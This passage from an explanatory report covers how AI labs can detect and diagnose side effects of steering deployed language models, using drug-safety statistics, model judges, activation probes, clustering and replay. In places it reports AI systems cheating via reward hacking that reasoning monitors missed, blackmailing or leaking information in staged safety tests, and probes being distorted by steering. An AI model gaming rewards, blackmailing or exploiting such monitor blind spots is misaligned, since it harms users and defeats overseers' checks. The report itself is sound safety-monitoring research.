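Rates and ratios can both mislead if steered conversations differ from the others in ways that steering didn't cause. For example, a classifier might switch on a calming vector whenever a user seems upset. Suppose 3% of reports from upset users concern dismissive replies, whether or not the vector is on, compared with 1% of reports from everyone else. If the lab compares steered conversations with all the rest, it gets a PRR of 3.0 even though the vector has no effect on the share of reports about dismissive replies. Something similar probably happened with the 13% of signals that Evans and colleagues attributed to patients' underlying disease, because people who take a drug often already have symptoms of the illness it treats.

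If the lab steered only a random half of the flagged conversations, comparing the two halves would give a PRR of 1.0. Without a random split, the lab can calculate the PRR separately for each language, topic or type of customer. The European Medicines Agency reports that, in large international drug databases, analysing subgroups such as age and region separately finds more real reactions and produces a lower proportion of false alarms than one overall analysis. Small databases may not benefit, because each subgroup contains too few reports. Analysing subgroups also can't correct for differences the lab hasn't recorded, such as how upset the users were.

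Overlapping interventions can cause the same kind of mistake. Suppose the flattery clamp is harmless, but half of the clamped conversations also run with a vector for shorter answers, which raises reports of dismissive replies from 10 to 50 per million conversations. The half million conversations with both interventions would produce 25 reports, and the half million with only the clamp would produce 5. If none of the comparison conversations had the vector, the counts would be 30 and 100, as in the original table, and the lab would wrongly blame the clamp.

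The exposure record lets the lab separate conversations with the clamp alone, the vector alone, both or neither. Assigning the two interventions independently at random is even better, because the shorter-answers vector is then equally common among clamped and unclamped conversations. The lab still needs to count conversations with both interventions separately, because Hewitt's experiments showed that two interventions together can have an effect that neither has alone.

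Duplicates matter most when there are few reports. One user who complains in three places could meet the three-report minimum alone. Drug databases contain many duplicates. *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide*, an analysis of reports to the US Food and Drug Administration, removed about 3.4 million duplicates from 21.6 million records by keeping one record for each case number. That method would miss a duplicate if a doctor and a patient reported the same reaction under separate case numbers. With conversation identifiers, a lab can count each conversation once for each type of harm.

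Even genuine reports may come mostly from one source. *Facial Skincare Adverse Event Atlas and Safety Signals From openFDA Cosmetic Reports* applied disproportionality analysis to complaints about cosmetics and checked how much of each major signal came from a single product name. A lab could likewise check how many of its reports came from each business customer. If 25 of the 30 reports about the clamp came from one company's helpline, the cause might be that company's own instructions to the model.

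### Ten thousand combinations

A lab with 50 interventions and 200 types of complaint has 10,000 combinations to test. If none of the interventions had an effect and the lab tested each combination at the 5% level, it would expect about 500 false alarms. Requiring the lower end of a 95% interval to be above 1 would reduce this to roughly 250, because that rule flags only increases. Requiring a minimum number of reports per combination would remove more. Repeating the analysis every month, as drug regulators often do, would add more false alarms.

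The false discovery rate is the share of flagged combinations that are false alarms. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 combinations are real side effects, and that testing at the 5% level detects 80 of them. The other 9,900 combinations produce 495 false alarms, so 86% of the lab's 575 alarms are false. If the lab tests at the 0.1% level and detects 60 of the real side effects, it gets about 10 false alarms, so 14% of its alarms are false, but it misses 20 side effects that the 5% test would have detected.

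Tan and colleagues warn that the standard PRR and odds ratio can give too many false discoveries because they treat each combination separately. Both have adjusted versions. The strictest common correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, which here means testing at the 0.0005% level. The flattery clamp would still be flagged at this level, since chance would produce a chi-squared of 29 less than once in 10 million tests. With a tenth as many reports, it would fall far short of the threshold.

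The lab can also reduce the number of tests by choosing its complaint categories well. Drug databases classify reactions at several levels of detail, and the European Medicines Agency recommends the second most detailed level for routine screening. It also treats two terms as synonyms if someone reporting a single case couldn't reasonably be expected to choose between them. By that standard, "dismissive", "cold" and "uncaring" should probably be one category. "Bad tone" would be too broad, because it would combine dismissive replies to people in distress with blunt replies about spreadsheets.

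Staff still have to decide which alarms to read first. In a test on one quarterly update, Bate and colleagues found 1,004 combinations that passed their threshold. Of these, 307 involved potentially serious reactions, and 53 of the 307 involved new drugs. Only 12 of those 53 were missing from the reference works they checked. An AI lab could similarly sort its alarms by how serious the harm is, how recently it introduced the intervention and whether it already knew about the side effect. For ranking within each group, an estimate with an interval is more useful than a pass or fail. Tan and colleagues describe two combinations with an estimated ratio of 1.5, one with an interval from 1.05 to 4.95 and the other from 1.45 to 1.65. The second estimate is much more certain, but the first effect could be large.

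### Use on reports about AI systems

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a PRR, reporting odds ratio or information component calculated from reports about AI systems. The closest work is the statistical test by Dai and colleagues, which identified groups already known to have worse outcomes in mortgage decisions. The test compares groups of people who use the same system rather than comparing systems, and it requires the size of each group. It is therefore closer to an analysis of rates than to the methods regulators use when they don't know how many people took a drug.

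Existing databases of AI incidents are poorly suited to disproportionality analysis. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted about 1,200 incidents and 5,300 related reports in the AI Incident Database in October 2025. These are mostly media reports, so the number of reports about an incident reflects how much press coverage it received rather than how often such incidents happen. The main data fields listed in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) include the alleged developer and the company that deployed the system, but none covers steering. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds that studying incidents in aggregate requires a common way of classifying and reporting them.

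Researchers who study AI incidents have mostly tried to estimate exposure instead. Abraham and colleagues point out that the number of reported incidents depends on how often a system causes harm, how much people use it and how likely they are to report problems. For self-driving cars, they could divide incidents by the miles driven in California, where companies must report collisions. For deepfakes, they had to estimate use from the popularity of the main software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, which is only a rough proxy for the number of deepfakes people made. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) applies a similar approach to chatbots and self-harm, and concludes that imperfect public data can still support a useful analysis.

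Disproportionality analysis would be most useful in a shared complaints database that covered many assistants but had no record of how often people used them. Officials could not tell from a high ratio whether steering was responsible for dismissive replies or whether the assistant was popular with people in distress. But a high ratio would give them a specific reason to ask the developer for its exposure records. If every company also had to submit its monthly number of conversations, officials could calculate complaint rates and would have much less need for the ratios.

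## Searching logged traffic for unreported harm

A lab can search its logs for harms nobody reports. If it can define a harm in advance, it can have a classifier or a second language model read the conversations, or attach a probe to the steered model's activations. If it can't, it can sort conversations into groups and read a description of each group, or have a model describe how steered replies differ from unsteered ones. Researchers have tried all of these methods on language models, some of them on real traffic, but nobody appears to have published results from using one to find side effects of steering in a product.

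### Model judges

A lab can use a model as a judge by giving it a definition of the harm, with examples at each level of severity, and a transcript to rate. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe". It gave 0.076% of conversations a severe rating for distorting reality, for example by confirming a user's delusion about a government plot.

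That is 7.6 conversations in 10,000, close to the 6 in 10,000 of the running example, so a lab can at least attempt a search for harm this rare. The screening step kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, and over 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's. But the scale has only four levels, so a "moderate" from Opus counts as agreeing with a human's "severe". If Opus had wrongly rated even 1 in 2,000 ordinary conversations severe, those mistakes would make up about two thirds of the 0.076%.

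Users gave the worrying conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a lab that relied on feedback buttons would have missed many of them. Sharma and colleagues also found that such conversations became more common in user feedback over the year, particularly after May 2025, when Anthropic released new models. They did not attribute the increase to the models, because the people giving feedback may also have changed. A comparison group observed at the same time avoids this problem.

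### Why most flags are false

Suppose the developer in the running example has a classifier that catches 90% of dismissive replies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. A second reviewer then reads only the flagged conversations.

| Per million conversations | Steered | Unsteered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissive replies | 600 | 200 | 3.0 |
| Correct flags | 540 | 180 | 3.0 |
| False flags | 9,994 | 9,998 | 1.0 |
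| All flags | 10,534 | 10,178 | 1.03 |
| Confirmed by an equally accurate second reviewer | 586 | 262 | 2.2 |
| Confirmed by a stricter second reviewer | 496 | 172 | 2.9 |

Only about 5% of the steered conversations that the classifier flags are harmful, because harmless conversations are far more common. It flags 1.05% of steered conversations and 1.02% of unsteered ones, so a threefold difference in actual harm nearly disappears. To detect that difference from the flags alone, the lab would need about 1.3 million conversations in each group instead of 39,000.

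A second reviewer with the same error rates restores most of the difference. A stricter reviewer that also confirms 90% of the correct flags, but only 1 in 1,000 of the false ones, brings the ratio back to 2.9. The lab then needs about 50,000 conversations in each group. These produce roughly 1,000 flags in total, few enough for people or an expensive model to read.

This calculation assumes that the second reviewer's mistakes are independent of the classifier's. In practice, the conversations that the classifier wrongly flags look dismissive, such as a curt answer to an upset user who had asked for one, so they may mislead the reviewer too. If the reviewer wrongly confirmed 10% of the false flags, the ratio would be only 1.3. The lab should therefore measure the reviewer's accuracy on flagged conversations rather than on a random sample.

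Error rates that differ between the groups are worse. If the classifier mistook some of the clamped assistant's plainer replies for dismissive ones, its false-flag rate might be 1.1% for steered conversations and 1% for the others. That difference would add about 1,000 false flags per million steered conversations, nearly three times as many flags as the real harm adds. So the lab has to hide from its reviewers which group each conversation came from, and estimate the false-flag rate separately for each group.

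Finding out how many harms the classifier misses is harder still. The steered group has 60 missed dismissive replies among about 989,000 unflagged conversations, so a random check of 10,000 of those conversations would find an average of 0.6 missed replies. The lab could instead plant known examples and count how many the classifier catches, although planted examples may be easier to catch than real ones. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines many ratings from a model judge with a few human labels. This approach shortened the average time to an alarm when a question-answering model began making more errors. Wrong answers are probably far more common than dismissive replies, so a lab would need many more human labels to use the approach here.

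### Activation probes

To build a probe, a lab collects examples with and without the behaviour, runs them through the model, and trains a small classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The probe then scores each token, combines the scores, and raises a flag if the result passes a threshold. This takes very little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations.

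In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and compared the probes with a language model that read the same requests. Google has since put such probes into its products.

| | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
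| Harmless cybersecurity questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the judge. Sending the judge the 8% of cases where the probe's output was least certain produced fewer errors than using either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) likewise describes probes as less accurate than language-model classifiers when used alone, and as often paired with one.

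Kramár and colleagues found that a simple probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99% of attacks buried in very long inputs, because the few harmful tokens barely moved the average. The probe they selected used the highest score from any short stretch of text and missed 3%. Averaging could also hide a single dismissive reply in a long late-night conversation. They tested their probes only on what users wrote, so a lab looking for dismissive replies would have to train and test a new probe on the model's output.

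Matching activations to requests is also an engineering problem, because a commercial server processes many users' requests in one pass and reshuffles them at every step. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes software that tracks which activations belong to which request, and it separates probes that can stop a reply midway from those that run asynchronously. Asynchronous probes are enough for counting side effects.

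Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) uses probes to detect reward hacking, in which an AI agent earns a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. The researchers found a direction in the activations by subtracting averages over simple synthetic code examples, the usual way to make a steering vector. They report that their probes caught cheating missed by monitors reading the model's written reasoning, and worked on data well beyond their training examples.

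The models Goodfire studied cheated in 50 to 96% of runs. If half of runs involve cheating, a classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will be correct in 99% of its flags. On the clamped assistant, where side effects are rare, the same classifier is correct in only 5% of its flags. Success at detecting reward hacking therefore does not show that probes can find rare side effects without a second review.

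### How steering can distort a probe

A probe on a steered model reads the same activations that the intervention changes. In the simplest case, the probe multiplies the activations h by a list of weights w and adds a constant, giving the score s = w·h + b. If the lab steers at the layer the probe reads, the score becomes

s′ = s + α(w·v)

and if it clamps a feature there, the score becomes

s′ = s + (c − f)(w·d)

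Steering at a fixed coefficient shifts every token's probe score by the same amount. The scores keep their order, but a threshold chosen on unsteered traffic is now in the wrong place. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates probes by AUROC, a standard accuracy measure that gives the probability that a random example of the behaviour scores higher than a random example without it. AUROC would not show the misplaced threshold, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

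Clamping can also change the order, because the shift depends on f, the activation the feature would have had. Suppose the lab monitors its flattery clamp with a warmth probe whose direction overlaps with the flattery feature's. The warmth score will fall most in conversations where the assistant would have flattered most, whether or not the replies became less kind. At later layers, the effect passes through further computation, and no simple formula describes it.

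Probes and steering vectors are likely to overlap, since labs build them from similar data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* uses some of the same directions for both probing and steering. *Curveball Steering* (2026) uses a classifier's score on steered activations to check how far the steering has moved them. Such a score measures the steering itself, so it is poor evidence of how the steering affected the reply.

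*SteeringFrames* (2026) comes closest to showing such a failure. The researchers changed a model's input to push its activations towards a chosen behaviour. A probe based on the refusal direction normally distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. Under a change that made the model more compliant, and so more likely to do harm, the AUROC fell to 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing. This is only indirect evidence about steering, because the researchers changed the input and not the activations directly.

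A more general worry is that steering puts a model into states that no prompt produces, where a probe trained on ordinary conversations has never been tested. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steering almost surely produces such states. A model has a limited vocabulary and input length, so there are only finitely many prompts, and each produces one set of activations. These sets are isolated points in a continuous space, so adding a steering vector to one of them will almost surely land between the points. The proof covers vectors made in the usual way, by subtracting averages. Even a vector designed to land exactly on a point would miss at the next token.

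In further tests on three small open models, an algorithm that can recover a prompt from its ordinary activations failed at the first token in every case when given steered activations.

The theorem gives only weak support to the worry about probes. It rules out an exact match between steered and ordinary activations, but even a change far too small to alter a single word would prevent one. A probe's reading depends on how far the activations move and in which direction. When Mishra and colleagues searched for the ordinary activations nearest to the steered ones, they usually recovered the original prompt, so the steered activations had usually stayed closer to that prompt's than to any other's. They did not establish how close steered activations are to ordinary ones in general, and they did not test any probes.

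Other work suggests that the danger grows with steering strength. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models steering as pushing a model's activations away from their normal region, which makes output less reliable the further they move. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range, which can be harmless or harmful.

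A lab can avoid much of the problem by applying the probe to activations that the intervention doesn't change. Layers below the steering layer compute their activations from the text alone, so a probe there is unaffected by steering, but it may miss behaviour that is detectable only in later layers. The lab could also run a finished conversation through an unsteered copy of the model and apply the probe there. This requires a second pass, so it may be practical only for a sample of conversations. Both methods should work given how the models compute activations, but neither seems to have been tested on a steered product.

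### Clustering conversations to find unknown harms

Judges and probes can find only harms that someone has thought to define. In 2024 Anthropic introduced a tool that starts from the conversations instead. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
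2. An algorithm groups similar answers.
3. A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a summary.
4. The tool drops groups with too few users or conversations, and a model removes any summary that still contains private information.

Clio shows analysts groups of conversations and the size of each group, but not the conversations themselves. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for guessing.

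In October 2024, Anthropic launched a model that could operate a computer, then ran Clio to look for misuse it had not foreseen. It also used Clio to check its safety classifiers, by comparing how often they flagged each group of conversations with a second model's rating of how concerning the group was. The classifiers wrongly flagged people who wanted help with job applications or were discussing the statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and often missed translations of sexual content. The developer of the clamped assistant could use the same comparison to find harmless conversations that its classifier wrongly flags as dismissive.

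Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes the tool's current version, now called Anthropic Insights, and a pilot in which three outside research groups each used it on about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the company's guidance to those groups on the tool's limits. Anthropic measured the published accuracy on topics, not on judgements about how the model behaved. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in every one, so Anthropic recommends including an option such as "nothing notable". The summaries also tend to exaggerate, and may describe simple agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic strongly advises against using the tool's groupings of conversations to estimate how common a harm is.

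Two clustering runs on the same data also produce different groups, so a lab that clustered its steered and unsteered conversations separately would find differences even if the clamp did nothing. The lab should cluster them together, with the labels hidden, and only then use the exposure records to count how many conversations in each group were steered. If a group is mostly steered, the lab can define the behavior it shows and measure it with a judge.

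Tamkin and colleagues say the tool is not useful for finding rare harms. A sample of 250,000 steered conversations would contain about 150 dismissive replies. If the model's answers described them by topic (a divorce, a bereavement, a lost job), they would be scattered among thousands of ordinary conversations on the same subjects.

### Automated comparison of replies

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, used a language model to look for differences between a model before and after an intervention. They gave both versions the same prompts and sorted the prompts by subject. For each subject, the language model compared about 20 pairs of replies and proposed a difference between the versions. A judge then used that description to score new replies without being told which version had produced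 them. The method kept only descriptions that helped the judge tell the versions apart, after correcting for the number of descriptions tested. Each description cost about 9 cents to produce and test.

The method identified the right persona in every run of a test on 36 personas that the researchers had secretly added through prompts. It also found unplanned side effects from ten small factual edits to Llama 3 8B, some of them related to Albania. After the edits, the model often drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union in answers about other topics, and it became more willing to justify harm or deception. Ordinary yes-or-no tests had shown almost no change.

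The interventions in that study changed the models' parameters or prompts, but the method needs only the text of the replies, so a lab could apply it to steering. It would suit widespread changes, such as a clamp that makes every answer a little blunter. It would almost certainly miss the rise in dismissive replies. Twenty steered replies chosen at random would contain an average of 0.012 dismissive ones, and even a judge given a perfect description of the harm would reach an AUROC of only 0.5002. The smallest differences that Pope and colleagues confirmed were around 0.57. Suppose conversations with upset users made up 1% of traffic and contained all the dismissive replies. Even if the lab used only those conversations, the AUROC would be 0.52. The lab would need far more than 20 pairs per subject.

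The method's findings also depend on the choice of prompts. In a model trained to forget Harry Potter, the researchers found no confirmed differences on prompts about personality and values, but about ten on prompts that asked it to complete factual sentences. These included vaguer and less accurate answers.

### Sampling small groups

A search of the logs is more efficient when it oversamples conversations where harm is likely, as OpenAI's researchers suggested doing in tests before release. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for harm in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use.

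Suppose a quick screen for distress selects 10,000 of every million steered conversations, and these include 540 of the million's 600 dismissive replies. The lab grades all 10,000, plus a random 10,000 of the remaining 990,000. Each dismissive reply in the random sample counts as 99, because the lab graded one in 99 of those conversations. This gives an unbiased estimate of the total from 20,000 conversations instead of a million, but the estimate is imprecise because the random sample will usually contain one dismissive reply or none. The lab still needs that sample because it is the only check on people whose distress the screen doesn't recognise.

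The screen should use only what the user wrote before the first steered reply, because an upset user who gets a cold answer may stop talking about their feelings.

### Privacy and missing logs

Privacy protections remove much of the detail needed to search for localised harm. Clio's minimum group size hides people with unusual problems to protect their privacy, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially for future outside studies. For its own safety investigations, Anthropic switches the minimums off, allows results to be traced to accounts, and limits access to a few authorised staff. A search for side effects in small groups would probably need similar arrangements.

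The privacy protections may also be weaker than they look. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested their own copy of Clio and showed that an outsider who plants conversations can sometimes get it to reveal another user's medical details. Anthropic considers this attack impractical against the real system, and auditors at Imperial College London could not identify any user from the pilot's data in two weeks. *Urania* (2025) offers a similar tool with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can affect the published results. According to *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026), that guarantee protects a single conversation, not everything one person has written.

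Some conversations are never available to search. Anthropic excluded business customers from its published Clio results and the 2026 pilot, and even its safety investigations exclude certain trusted organisations whose contracts forbid Anthropic from keeping their data. These gaps could matter a great deal when an intervention is active only under certain conditions. For example, Anthropic expected the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 to affect fewer than 0.1% of organisations, and a search of consumer chats might have missed most of them.

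If a lab can't keep a customer's data, it could run the classifier and the second review during the conversation, then save only the number of confirmed harms in each group. The customer would have to agree to this, and the lab couldn't use the text later to investigate a new question or replay a flagged conversation without the clamp. Otherwise, the lab has to rely on customers to search their own logs.

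### Harm after the conversation ends

Even complete logs don't record what happens after the user leaves. Sharma and colleagues could confirm that a conversation had distorted someone's beliefs or actions only if the person showed it in the transcript, for example by returning to say they regretted sending a message Claude had written. They found signs of people acting on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, which they treat as a probable lower bound because many people who regret following a chatbot's advice won't return to say so.

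A lab could search the same user's later conversations for signs of regret, where its privacy rules allow, but this search would miss anyone who stopped using the model because of the clamp. Sending a short survey to a random sample of everyone originally assigned to each group would reach some of those people, though upset people may be the least likely to answer.

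## Establishing the cause and responding

A signal of harm doesn't show whether the intervention caused it. For a single bad reply, a lab can often find out by replaying the stored conversation without the intervention. Replay works less well for long conversations, and it can't show what happens to users afterwards. The lab may also have to respond before it knows the cause.

### How doctors judge a single case

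If a patient develops a rash a week after starting a new drug, the doctor considers the timing and looks for other explanations, such as an infection. The doctor can then stop the drug to see whether the rash clears up (dechallenge), and perhaps give it again to see whether the rash returns (rechallenge). *Measures used in assessing causality*, a table in a US Food and Drug Administration file, lists these checks and several others, including dose response and whether other people have reacted to the same substance.

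Each check has weaknesses. Many rashes clear up without treatment, so an improvement after stopping the drug may be a coincidence. If the harm is permanent, stopping the drug can't show what caused it. Giving the drug again, called rechallenge, provides stronger evidence, but doctors hesitate to repeat a dose that may have nearly killed someone. The Naranjo scale, a questionnaire from 1981, scores this evidence. A case gains one point if the reaction improved after withdrawal and two if it returned on reintroduction, but loses one if it also returned with a placebo.

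The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC), which works with the World Health Organization's drug-monitoring programme, typically needs more than one report to identify a signal. According to its *Clinical assessment*, UMC judges a series of reports by criteria that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed in 1965. These criteria include the strength of the association, its consistency across studies and whether larger doses cause more harm.

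Most of these checks have an equivalent for a steered model.

| Check in medicine | Equivalent for a steered model |
|---|---|
| Timing | The exposure record shows that the intervention was on before the harm |
| Other explanations | Other changes to the product, known faults, or the user's own instructions |
| Dechallenge | Replay with the intervention off |
| Rechallenge | Replay with the intervention on |
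| Dose response | Replay at other strengths |
| Placebo | Replay with a random vector of the same size |
| Objective evidence | The transcript |

### Replaying a stored conversation

A replay has four steps:

1. The lab takes the conversation up to the last user message before the suspect reply, and loads the same model, standing instructions and tool results.
2. It generates the next reply many times with the intervention on, off, at other strengths, and replaced by random vectors of the same size.
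3. It shuffles the replies and hides the settings from the graders.
4. It compares the rate of harm under each setting.

One replay per setting would prove little, because the model's replies vary between runs. When the lab switches the intervention off, it also has to recompute the intermediate results that models usually store for the earlier part of a conversation to save time. If it reused results from a steered run, the steering would still affect the supposedly unsteered replies.

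The random control has to match the size of the change. For a steering vector, the lab replaces v with a random vector r of the same length and keeps the coefficient α. A clamp changes some tokens more than others, so the control has to follow the same pattern:

h′ = h + (c − f)r

Here r has the same length as the feature's direction, and c − f is the size of the clamp's change at that token.

Suppose a user of the assistant in the running example describes a family crisis, gets a curt reply and complains. The lab replays the conversation 200 times per setting and uses 19 random directions. These figures are invented.

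| Setting | Dismissive replies |
|---|---|
| Clamp off | 2% |
| Half the clamp's change | 10% |
| Clamp as released | 30% |
| Random directions, average | 3% |
| Random directions, highest of 19 | 7% |

In the replay, the clamp raised the rate of dismissive replies from 2% to 30%, an increase of 28 percentage points with a margin of error of about 7. If the clamp never prevents a dismissive reply that would otherwise have occurred, the chance that it caused this one is (30 − 2) / 30, or 93%. With the overall rates of 6 and 2 per 10,000, the same calculation gives only a two-in-three chance. The replay estimate is better because it measures the risk in this conversation rather than in average traffic.

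To estimate the clamp's overall effect, a lab needs to replay a random sample of conversations. If it replays only the clamped conversations that drew complaints, it selects cases in which the clamp probably did harm. It should also replay conversations that drew complaints in the comparison group, this time with the clamp on, which could reveal cases in which the clamp improves the reply. If all the dismissive replies occur among the 1% of users who are in distress, the rates in that group are 2% without the clamp and 6% with it. About 400 conversations with distressed users, each replayed once with the clamp on and once with it off, would usually be enough to detect the difference.

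No lab appears to have published results from replaying product conversations to find the cause of a steering side effect. OpenAI used a similar method on recent ChatGPT conversations, but to compare successive models.

### What a replay leaves out

When a clamp has been on since the start of a conversation, regenerating just the last reply without it measures only part of its effect. Suppose the assistant is curt in its second reply, the user becomes defensive, and the seventh reply is dismissive. If the lab switches the clamp off for the seventh reply alone, the model still reads its earlier curt reply and may continue in the same tone, which could lead the lab to conclude wrongly that the clamp wasn't the cause.

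To measure the full effect, the lab has to restart from the user's first message. The real user's later messages no longer fit, because they answered replies that the unclamped model might not have given. Another language model could play the user. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a simulated deployment that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real deployment data. But that doesn't show that a simulated user would behave like a person in distress. A simulated user might patiently explain the problem again after a cold reply, whereas a real one might close the app.

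Tool use also makes an agent's conversations hard to replay. The lab can supply the recorded result of a web search, but an unsteered agent might search for something else, and a live search would return today's results. Mismatches like these caused most of the largest errors in OpenAI's simulation. The lab also has to run the replays without access to real files and accounts. If it has retired the original model, replaying the conversation on a newer one won't show why the original failed.

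Replay can't reproduce anything that happened to the user later, such as a worse night after a dismissive reply or a failed exam after months of excessive encouragement. For these harms, the lab has to compare randomly assigned groups of users. Withdrawing the intervention from one group is a kind of dechallenge, but it won't detect harm that persists after the intervention stops. Rechallenge on real users is harder to defend because it would expose people to something the lab already suspects of hurting them.

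### Choosing control vectors

A random vector is supposed to show what happens when a lab disturbs the model by the same amount without aiming for a particular effect. Work by a team at the UK AI Security Institute suggests that some supposedly neutral controls can have large effects. This account comes from Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, a news summary labelled as AI-generated.

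The team repeated an Anthropic safety test, in which a model working as an agent has an opportunity to blackmail someone, on the open model GLM-5. They steered GLM-5 with vectors meant to make it less aware that it was being tested, to see whether it would behave worse. For comparison, they built control vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as a pair about a woman putting a book on the bottom shelf or the top shelf.

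The bookshelf vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as one of the vectors designed to reduce test awareness. The model typically resorted to blackmail when steered towards the bottom shelf, but never did when steered towards the top shelf, where it often stated that it was in a test. Some effects also reversed as the steering strength increased. The team still thought Anthropic's experiments were probably detecting real changes in behaviour under test, but wanted more evidence.

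*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card in which random controls had "substantially smaller effects" than the vector of interest. This is compatible with the result for the vector built from two real sentences, because the results come from different models and that vector is not random. It may contain features that affect the model for reasons nobody intended.

Truly random vectors can also affect a model's behavior. *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* describes steering Qwen3.6 27B between expecting a script to check its answer and expecting a person to judge it. A reader then tried a random vector of the same length. In a staged scenario, the model leaked information in 94% of runs when the reader subtracted the random vector and 48% when the reader added it, compared with 34% and 92% for the original vector. On a test of factual accuracy, the random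 vector made almost no difference. The reader described the work as rushed, so the exact figures are weak evidence. But they suggest that a lab should test its controls on the suspected harm, because a control that has little effect on a standard test may still have an effect elsewhere.

They also suggest using many random vectors instead of one. In the invented replay, the flattery clamp produced more dismissive replies than any of the 19 random directions. If the flattery direction were no different from the others, it would rank worst of the 20 5% of the time.

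Beating random vectors still doesn't show that a vector works through the behaviour in its name. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, propose a stricter control, which is a vector built in the same way for a competing behaviour. They made one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and another for utilitarian ethics, which judges it by the welfare it produces. A language model scored every reply from 0 to 1 on its use of each framework. A vector's specificity for its target is

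specificity = target score with its own vector − target score with the competitor's vector

In three open models, prompting for one of the two frameworks raised that framework's score and lowered the other's, but the two steering vectors had much the same effect as each other on both scores. In the main experiment, average specificity stayed below 1/12 of a point at every positive strength. At the highest strength, between a twentieth and a third of the paired replies matched word for word.

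The reason lies in how the researchers built the vectors. Any two vectors can be split into a shared part, s, and a part that separates them, d:

v₁ = s + d and v₂ = s − d

The part that distinguished one ethical framework from another made up only 5 to 8% of each vector's squared length. The rest mostly steered the model towards applying some ethical framework in general. Vectors for optimistic and pessimistic tones had much less in common, and at a higher strength they did move replies in different directions. Xu and Sun tested only 32 situations on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so vectors for other behaviours may be easier or harder to separate.

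A suitable comparison for the flattery clamp might be turning down a feature for enthusiasm by the same amount. If that produced just as many dismissive replies, the harm would probably come from something the two changes share, such as making the assistant less expressive.

The lab can decide whether the released clamp does harm just by comparing the model's behavior with the clamp on and off. The controls help it choose a remedy. If random vectors cause the same harm, the disturbance is too large and the lab should reduce it. If only the flattery clamp causes it, the lab may need a cleaner direction or a different method.

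### Switching off, reducing or replacing the intervention

| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off | The harm is serious or the benefit is small | Users lose the benefit |
| Lower the coefficient | A weaker setting keeps the benefit and does less harm | The effects may not shrink in proportion |
| Narrow the trigger | The harm falls on conversations the lab can identify | The classifier makes mistakes |
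| Retrain the model | The lab wants the change permanently | It takes longer and can have its own side effects |
| Warn users | Users can do something about the risk | Those most at risk may not read or understand it |

At full release, the flattery clamp causes about 4,000 extra dismissive replies a day, so leaving it on during a week's investigation would cause about 28,000. Most users lose little when the clamp is off, so the lab should switch it off when it sees a strong signal and establish the cause afterwards, using replays that no user sees. Switching off the clamp is quicker than restoring an older model, which OpenAI had to do with GPT-4o, because the same model can keep running.

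A rollback may not restore the old product exactly. If the lab rewrote its standing instructions after introducing the clamp, perhaps to offset the assistant's bluntness, those instructions could make the assistant gush once the clamp is removed. Even in an emergency, the lab should test the unclamped model with the instructions it will run under. A fall in complaints after a rollback doesn't prove that the clamp caused them, because publicity may have faded at the same time.

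Lowering the clamp's strength is a good option when it keeps most of the benefit. In the invented replay, halving the clamp's change cut dismissive replies from 30% to 10%. The lab would also have to measure flattery at that setting and test several strengths, because the effects on GLM-5 did not always change steadily with strength.

Warnings work best for business customers. A company that runs a crisis helpline could ask for a version without the clamp if it knew about the risk. Telling ordinary users that the assistant may sometimes be cold would do little for someone who opens the app in distress.

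### Steering only some conversations

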